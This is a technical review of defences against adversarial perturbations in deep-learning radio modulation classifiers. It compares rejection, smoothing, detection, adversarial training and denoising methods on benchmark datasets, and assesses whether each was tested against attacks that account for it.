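A softmax classifier assigns every signal to one of its known modulations, even if the signal fits none of them. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2021) adds a reject option called neural rejection. This method passes VT-CNN2's last-layer outputs to a support vector machine, which compares each window with stored training examples. The similarity falls off exponentially with squared distance, so a window far from all the examples gets a low score for every modulation. The receiver rejects the window if its highest score is below a threshold.

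The method relies on the finding that the difference between a clean window and its perturbed copy grew from layer to layer in the network. By the last layer, it was much larger than the difference caused by random noise of the same power. The network was also trained with added noise and softened labels, which assign 91% to the true class instead of 100%, to reduce its overconfidence.

They set the threshold so that the receiver rejects 10% of the clean windows it would have labelled correctly. Their attacker knows the weights and the threshold, takes one step along the gradient, and succeeds only if the wrong label also scores above the threshold. The table shows results for five modulations at an SNR of 10 dB, with rejections counted as correct answers.

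| Modulation | No defence, PSR −20 dB | Rejection, PSR −20 dB | No defence, PSR −10 dB | Rejection, PSR −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-SSB | 16.5% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 59.2% |
| 8PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0% | 5.9% |
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| BPSK | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| PAM4 | 86.3% | 82.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |

The defence helps greatly with some modulations at −20 dB but does little for the three phase-shift keyings at −10 dB. Counting rejections as correct also overstates its benefit in the case the paper considers, an eavesdropper listening to a hostile transmitter. If the aim is only to hide the modulation, a rejected window works as well as a mislabelled one. Zhang and colleagues answer that a rejection at least saves the eavesdropper from wasting effort on decoding with the wrong scheme.

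### Voting over noisy or shifted copies

Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of a window, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and takes a vote. Kim and colleagues used 20 copies and added a statistical test that makes the receiver abstain if the two leading labels could plausibly be tied. When an attacker made one 64-QAM window look like 16-QAM, the copies voted 14 to 6 for 64-QAM. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 11.5% of the time, so the receiver abstained at the 95% level, though 15 votes would have been enough for it to choose a label. For another 64-QAM window, disguised as 8PSK, all 20 copies voted for 64-QAM. These are two chosen examples, and Kim and colleagues give no success rate for the vote.

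A vote restores the correct label only if the perturbed window lies near the decision boundary. If the perturbation has moved the window far into the wrong class, the classifier will give all 20 copies the same wrong label. Both cases occurred in the earlier noise tests on single windows.

Smoothing also comes with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ on every I and Q value, and the leading label's probability under noise is at least p, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

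R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. (This is the form for two labels that share all the votes. The general formula replaces Φ⁻¹(p) with half the difference between the values for the leader and the runner-up.) The guarantee holds for any attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

R is small, though. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence on RML2016.10a. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the test can only establish that p is at least 99.93%, which makes R about 3.2σ. A perturbation of that size has an energy of about 10σ², while the smoothing noise has 256σ² across the window's 256 values, so the guarantee stops 14 dB below the noise power. The paper settles on σ = 0.001, which is about −15 dB relative to the signal if the magnitudes in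 each stored window sum to 1. The certified limit is then a PSR of −29 dB at best, and most of the attacks described above are stronger than that. More noise would extend the guarantee but reduce clean accuracy.

The defense combines smoothing with a low-pass filter, because the signals in the dataset are concentrated at low frequencies while the perturbations spread over the whole band. On average, this raised accuracy by 19% under the one-step attack and 18% under PGD. The perturbation power removed by the filter can't explain gains that large, since on average the filter weakens the perturbation by only 0.5 dB more than the signal. For AM-SSB, it weakens the signal by 9.8 dB and the perturbation by only 3.0 dB. A better explanation may be that the attacks targeted a network without the filter. The paper describes no attack that takes the filter into account, and an attacker who knew about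 the filter could put all the perturbation's power into the band it passes.

A receiver could also check for an attack by classifying the same recording from several starting points and flagging it if the labels disagree. Flowers and colleagues found that moving the window by half a symbol weakens an attack considerably but hardly affects clean signals. They measured the effect on accuracy but did not build a detector, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Universal perturbations would probably escape this check because they keep working after a shift. An attacker who expected the check could also try to evade it by averaging the gradient over several shifts.

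### Statistical tests and trained detectors

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, test groups of windows for changes in two statistics. The first is the peak-to-average power ratio, which differs between modulations and doesn't change when the channel weakens the whole signal. The second is the entropy of the softmax output, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it. For each statistic, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a group of suspect windows with a group of clean ones. The resulting p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups came from the same source.

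The tests used BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM windows of 1,024 samples, perturbed with one gradient-sign step at ε = 0.1. The entropy test separated perturbed from clean groups for all four modulations, with p-values of 0.000004 or less for groups of 50. The power-ratio test failed to detect the perturbation in 16-QAM at that group size (p = 0.24) and needed 200 windows to reach p = 0.014. It also gave p = 0.0044 when comparing two groups of clean BPSK windows, which would be a false alarm at the usual thresholds. That could be chance in a single draw, which is why such a test needs many repetitions.

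In the entropy experiment with three classes, clean outputs clustered near 100% for one class, while outputs for perturbed windows spread over a wide range, so many of the errors were not confident. The test would be less able to detect the perturbation if the attacker chose a size that left most windows far beyond the decision boundary. It also needs dozens of windows from the same source and can't show whether any single window was perturbed.

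Dong and colleagues instead trained a second network to classify each window as clean or attacked. It passed about 97% of clean windows and detected nearly all PGD windows at medium and high ε, but did worse on the Carlini–Wagner attack. The detector's usefulness depends on how common attacks are. If one window in 100 is perturbed and the detector flags it, it will also flag about three clean windows, so only about a quarter of its alarms will be real.

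Windows that pass go to the ordinary classifier, which mostly preserves its accuracy on clean signals. For the others, Dong and colleagues estimate how much each of the 128 samples helped or hurt the correct label, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. They delete the most harmful sample positions and retrain the classifier on attacked windows without those positions. At ε = 0.1, accuracy rose by about 25 points under the one-step attack, 51 under BIM and 34 under PGD, though the iterative attacks in these tests could not reach the full ε.

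The scheme needs labelled signals altered by the same attack as the unknown ones. A cooperative transmitter could send some, but an eavesdropper's target won't send any.

### Sets of labels with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single label with a set of labels that should contain the true one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

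The receiver first sets aside some clean, labelled windows for calibration and gives each the score −ln p(true class). With 99 windows and a 10% error rate, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 1.61, a probability of 20%, then the set for each new window contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. The 16-QAM window from the first section, with 70% for 16-QAM and 26% for 64-QAM, would get both labels.

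The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new window comes from the same source as the calibration windows, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate.

An attack breaks the assumption about the source. The score −ln p(true class) is the cross-entropy loss, which the gradient-sign method increases, so the attack pushes the true label's score towards the top rank. If the classifier then assigns 98% probability to a wrong class, the prediction set contains only that label, which looks like the most certain answer. Calibrating on attacked windows would restore the guarantee only for windows attacked in the same way.

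*Conformal Shield* instead treats unusually large sets as a sign of attack, but they hardly appear under the one-step attack. To catch weaker attacks, the paper adds up the scores for each label over all the windows cut from one longer signal. At a PSR of −20 dB, this total shifted visibly under all three attacks. But the paper gives no false-alarm or detection rate, and tests only modulations that the classifier normally recognises well. Its attacker has stolen the classifier's weights but doesn't try to keep the sets small.

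### Adversarial training

Detectors leave the vulnerable network as it is. Adversarial training changes the network by including perturbed windows in its training. With θ for the weights and δᵢ for the perturbation of window i, it looks for

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δᵢ)

where the limit ε applies to each I and Q value. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, finding the worst perturbation for the current weights. The outer minimisation is the defender's, finding weights for which even the worst perturbation does little damage. Setting every δᵢ to zero gives ordinary training.

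One round of training goes like this.

1. Take a batch of clean windows with their true labels.
2. Run an attack, usually PGD, on the network with its current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed windows, still with the true labels.
4. Backpropagate that loss to the weights and update them.
5. Discard the perturbations, since they no longer fit the new weights, and take the next batch.

If the attack in step 2 uses seven PGD iterations, each update needs eight forward and backward passes instead of one. The attack also only estimates the inner maximum, and training with a weak attack can produce a network that resists only that attack.

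*SafeAMC* applies this to a residual network (ResNet) and to the version of VT-CNN2 with longer filters. It trains with seven PGD steps and tests with 20 smaller ones, computed with full access to the trained network's weights. The table gives accuracy on RML2018.01a, averaged over SNRs from −20 to 30 dB.

| Network | PSR in training | Clean | PSR −25 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
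| VT-CNN2 | none | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT-CNN2 | −20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| VT-CNN2 | −15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| ResNet | none | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet | −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ResNet | −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

Adversarial training makes the networks far more accurate under attack, but it lowers the ResNet's accuracy on clean signals by 25 percentage points. The ResNet is then slightly less accurate on clean signals than the much simpler VT-CNN2. Training the ResNet with stronger perturbations didn't improve its accuracy at any perturbation size tested, so the strength used in training needs to be tuned.

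The paper also simulates an attacker who transmits the perturbed signal through a channel that adds noise at an SNR of 20 dB. At a PSR of −20 dB, the noise raised the ordinary ResNet's accuracy from 17.7% to 25.1%, but the adversarially trained one's only from 32.5% to 32.8%. Noise undoes part of the attack on the ordinary network, but adversarial training has already removed most of the effect that noise could undo. Part of the benefit of adversarial training measured in a direct-access test may therefore disappear when the attack is sent over the air.

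Other studies report a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. Hwang and colleagues trained VT-CNN2 for five passes on a mixture of clean and gradient-sign windows. Clean accuracy fell only from 54.0% to 51.5%, and accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 17.6% to 33.5%. Against DeepFool, it rose from 10.8% to just 15.4%. They didn't test PGD, which is the obvious check on a network trained on one-step examples. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller found that clean accuracy on their four modulations stayed at 99.9%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 48% to 77%.

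The number of similar modulations probably explains much of the difference. The 24-class dataset includes 128-QAM and 256-QAM, whose points lie so close together that a perturbation can make one constellation look like the other. On RML2016.10a, the network trained in *SafeAMC* seemed to treat 16-QAM and 64-QAM as one class. If the perturbation makes them indistinguishable, no training can teach the network to do better than guess between them, and it also loses the distinction on clean signals. *SafeAMC* suggests setting a separate perturbation limit for each modulation.

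### What a trained network looks at

To see which features the networks use, *SafeAMC* generated signals with 16 digital modulations at an SNR of 20 dB and perturbed them to look more like BPSK. Against the best possible classifier for such a channel, an effective perturbation would move every received symbol towards one of the two BPSK points.

On a QPSK signal, the perturbation for the adversarially trained network moved the symbols further towards the BPSK points than the perturbation for the ordinary network did. Even so, the adversarially trained network classified its signal correctly, while the ordinary network misclassified its signal as BPSK. On a signal that was already BPSK, the ordinary network's perturbation moved the symbols in seemingly random directions, yet its confidence in BPSK rose. The adversarially trained network's perturbation reduced the spread in Q, which makes sense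 because BPSK has no signal in Q.

The perturbation didn't reduce the spread in I, as an ideal one would. According to the paper, this is because only BPSK and PAM4 have almost nothing in Q, so Q alone is enough to separate them from the other 14 modulations. The evidence is only two plotted signals, but it fits the view that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns unrelated to the constellation.

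Whether adversarial training also prevents confident errors is unknown. *SafeAMC* and Hwang and colleagues report accuracy but not softmax confidence. Training should help somewhat within the perturbation limit used in training, because cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily. A window with 2% probability in the true class has a loss of 3.9, compared with 0.9 for a window with 40%. Beyond that limit, the training objective does not constrain confidence. Anyone who retrains a classifier this way could find out by recording the logits for the same test windows before and after.

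### Cleaning the input

A receiver can also try to remove the perturbation before classification, without changing the classifier. A denoising autoencoder, trained on pairs of perturbed and clean windows, compresses each window through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Hwang and colleagues' autoencoder barely changed accuracy under the gradient-sign attack (17.5% with it, 17.6% without), but raised accuracy under DeepFool from 10.8% to 21.2%.

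Hwang and colleagues found that the autoencoder nearly copied its input. Its training objective, which was to minimise the mean squared difference between its output and the clean window, helps to explain why. At ε = 0.005, a network that returns its input unchanged has an error of only 0.005², or 0.000025, so removing the perturbation could reduce the error very little, while blurring the signal could increase it much more.

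Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training*, kept only the first half of a trained autoencoder and built the classifier on top of it. They hoped that layers trained to compress signals would ignore faint patterns. Under a one-step attack at ε = 0.1, the resulting network was clearly more accurate than an ordinary one, whether the attacker used its real weights or the ordinary network's. It was slightly less accurate on clean signals.

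The defence also weakened the statistical test on softmax outputs. On groups of 50 windows, the test had given p-values near zero for the ordinary network, but with the defended network they rose to 0.02 for BPSK, 0.16 for QPSK and 0.5 for 8PSK. A defence that makes perturbed windows look normal to the classifier can also hide them from a detector that uses the classifier's output, so the two need testing together.

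#### The generative denoiser

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* borrows from image generators. During training it mixes a clean window x with random noise n,

xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·n

for random values of t between 0 and 1, and a small transformer learns to predict x from the mixture. It sees everything from pure noise to an almost clean signal, and never sees an attack. The idea is that real signals occupy a thin region of the space of all possible windows, and that the network learns to bring any window back to it.

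In use, the receiver sets t to specify how corrupted the network should assume the signal window is. Lower values of t remove more of the perturbation but also more of the signal. At an SNR of 10 dB with 24 modulations, clean accuracy was 37.7% at t = 0.70, 70.0% at 0.85 and 80.4% at 0.90. The paper uses 0.85. Because clean accuracy was still rising at 0.90, this choice probably lowers clean accuracy by more than ten percentage points compared with no denoising. Training the network took 1.2 GPU-hours, compared with 14.7 for adversarial training.

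#### The quantised bottleneck

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic tried much heavier compression. An encoder turns a window of 1,024 complex samples into 64 vectors, and a quantiser replaces each with one of 128 learned codewords. The window shrinks from 65,536 bits to 448, a factor of 146. A small perturbation should then vanish unless it changes which codeword replaces a vector.

Training follows the information bottleneck principle, which maximises

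I(Z;Y) − β·I(Z;X)

where I is mutual information, X the window, Y the target and Z the compressed version. The compressed version should reveal as much as possible about the target and as little as possible about everything else in the window.

They built two versions. The cleaning version is trained to reproduce the signal. Its decoder rebuilds the waveform from the codewords and passes it to an ordinary classifier. The other version is trained to predict the label, and its classifier takes the codewords directly as input. For comparison, they used an otherwise similar autoencoder without the quantiser. The table lists these results alongside those of the generative denoiser, with PSRs calculated for windows assumed to have unit power.

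| Defence | Test signals | Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative denoiser, t = 0.85 | 24 modulations, SNR 10 dB | PGD, ε = 0.1 (−17 dB) | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Generative denoiser, t = 0.85 | 24 modulations, SNR 10 dB | PGD, ε = 0.2 (−11 dB) | 70.0% | 37.1% |
| Quantised cleaning | 6 waveforms, high SNR | One step or PGD, small to medium ε | not stated | over 95% |
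| Cleaning without quantiser | 6 waveforms, high SNR | PGD, ε = 0.1 (−17 dB) | not stated | 54% |
| Quantised classifier | 6 waveforms, high SNR | PGD, ε = 0.1 (−17 dB) | 99.5% | about 90% |
| No defence | 6 waveforms, high SNR | PGD, ε = 0.1 (−17 dB) | 100% | about 33% |

The quantised versions have much higher accuracy, but they were tested on six waveforms that are easy to tell apart. Compression to 448 bits might well erase the difference between 128-QAM and 256-QAM, and nobody has tried it on them. The threat model also covers only an attacker who digitally alters stored or forwarded samples after the receiver has corrected for the channel.

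### Did the attacker know about the defence?

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it did not account for it. If the attacker computes the perturbation on the classifier alone and the receiver then cleans the signal, the test measures only how well the cleaning disrupts that attack. *SafeAMC* raises this objection to preprocessing and autoencoder defences. The table shows whether the main defences above were tested against attacks that accounted for them, against iterative attacks, and against more than a single size and type of perturbation.

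| Defence | Attack computed on the defended system | Iterative attack | Sizes and types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural rejection | Yes | No | Several sizes, one type |
| Filtered smoothing | Not described | PGD | Several sizes, two types |
| *Conformal Shield* | Classifier only | PGD, Carlini–Wagner | Several sizes, three types |
| Sample removal (Dong and colleagues) | Original classifier only | BIM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner | Several sizes, four types |
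| *SafeAMC* | Yes | PGD, 20 steps | Three sizes, one type |
| Autoencoder pre-training | Yes | No figures | One size, one type |
| Generative denoiser | Apparently not | PGD, BIM and others | Several sizes, seven types |
| Quantised cleaning | Apparently not | PGD | Several sizes, two types |
| Quantised classifier | Yes | PGD | Several sizes, two types |

No defence comfortably passes all three checks. *SafeAMC* comes closest, but it uses PGD in both training and testing. The generative denoiser was tested against the widest range of attacks, but there is no sign that any of them was computed through the denoiser.

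The paper's own results suggest that its attacks didn't take the denoiser into account. At t = 0.70, accuracy was 37.7% on clean windows and 39.0% under PGD at ε = 0.1. An attacker who accounted for the denoiser could have held accuracy to 37.7% by leaving the windows unchanged. At t = 0.85, accuracy was 46.7% under AutoAttack and 42.3% under plain PGD at the same ε. AutoAttack includes improved forms of PGD, so it should be the stronger attack when it targets the full system. Computing the gradient through the denoiser would be easy, because it is an ordinary differentiable network that runs once per window.

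The paper's answer to such doubts would presumably be that the denoiser needs no knowledge of the attack, whereas adversarial training prepares a network mainly for the attack used in training. Its comparison supports the point about adversarial training, since under the strongest DeepFool setting the adversarially trained network scored 30.2% and the denoiser 60.1%. But DeepFool stops just past the undefended classifier's decision boundary, so almost any processing may push the window back across it. The denoiser could still fail against an attacker who knows about it.

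*Conformal Shield* makes the related argument that attackers may well steal a model, but defenders can rarely predict which attack they will face, so training against known attacks is like an open-book exam. This is a fair criticism of adversarial training, and it applies equally to a detector tested only against attackers who don't try to evade it.

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic attack the quantised classifier with its own weights, but the attacker's gradient may still be poor, as with the binary-weight network discussed earlier, because choosing a codeword is a discrete step with no useful gradient and their quantiser picks codewords partly at random. The 90% may therefore be too high. Averaging the gradient over many random draws, or using an attack that needs no gradient, would show whether it is and by how much. The cleaning version of the defence scored slightly better than the classifier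 version, but its attacker seems to have targeted only the ordinary classifier, so the ranking could reverse in a fair test.

### Choosing a defence

Whether adversarial training improves accuracy depends mainly on how often attacks occur. If q is the share of windows under attack at a PSR of −20 dB, the ordinary ResNet in *SafeAMC* averages 60.8 − 43.1q percent accuracy, and the one adversarially trained at −20 dB averages 36.1 − 3.6q. The trained ResNet is therefore more accurate only if attackers perturb more than about 63% of the windows. For VT-CNN2 the threshold is 29%. Switching to the trained classifier would reduce accuracy for a receiver that mostly monitors friendly traffic, but would increase it substantially for an eavesdropper whose target perturbs everything it sends.

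These averages weight all errors equally. If a wrong label under attack does much more harm than one on clean traffic, adversarial training becomes worthwhile sooner.

The defenses need computation at different times. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation up front but adds none per window afterward. The generative denoiser takes little computation to train but runs a transformer on every window, and the cross-validated sets in *Conformal Shield* require ten networks. Smoothing needs the most computation in use. At 10 million samples per second, classifying 20 noisy copies of every 128-sample window means 1.6 million classifications per second, and 10,000 copies mean 780 million. Certification at that level is practical for recordings but not for live monitoring.

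Adversarial training currently has the strongest evidence behind it against an attacker who has the weights and knows the defence, but it lowers accuracy on clean signals. A denoiser or a filter may be enough against an outsider who works from a substitute network and doesn't know how the signal is processed before classification, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy if its setting is mild. Rejection suits a receiver that can ask for a retransmission or fall back on another method, such as a likelihood test. It is of little use to an eavesdropper, who gets only one chance at each signal.
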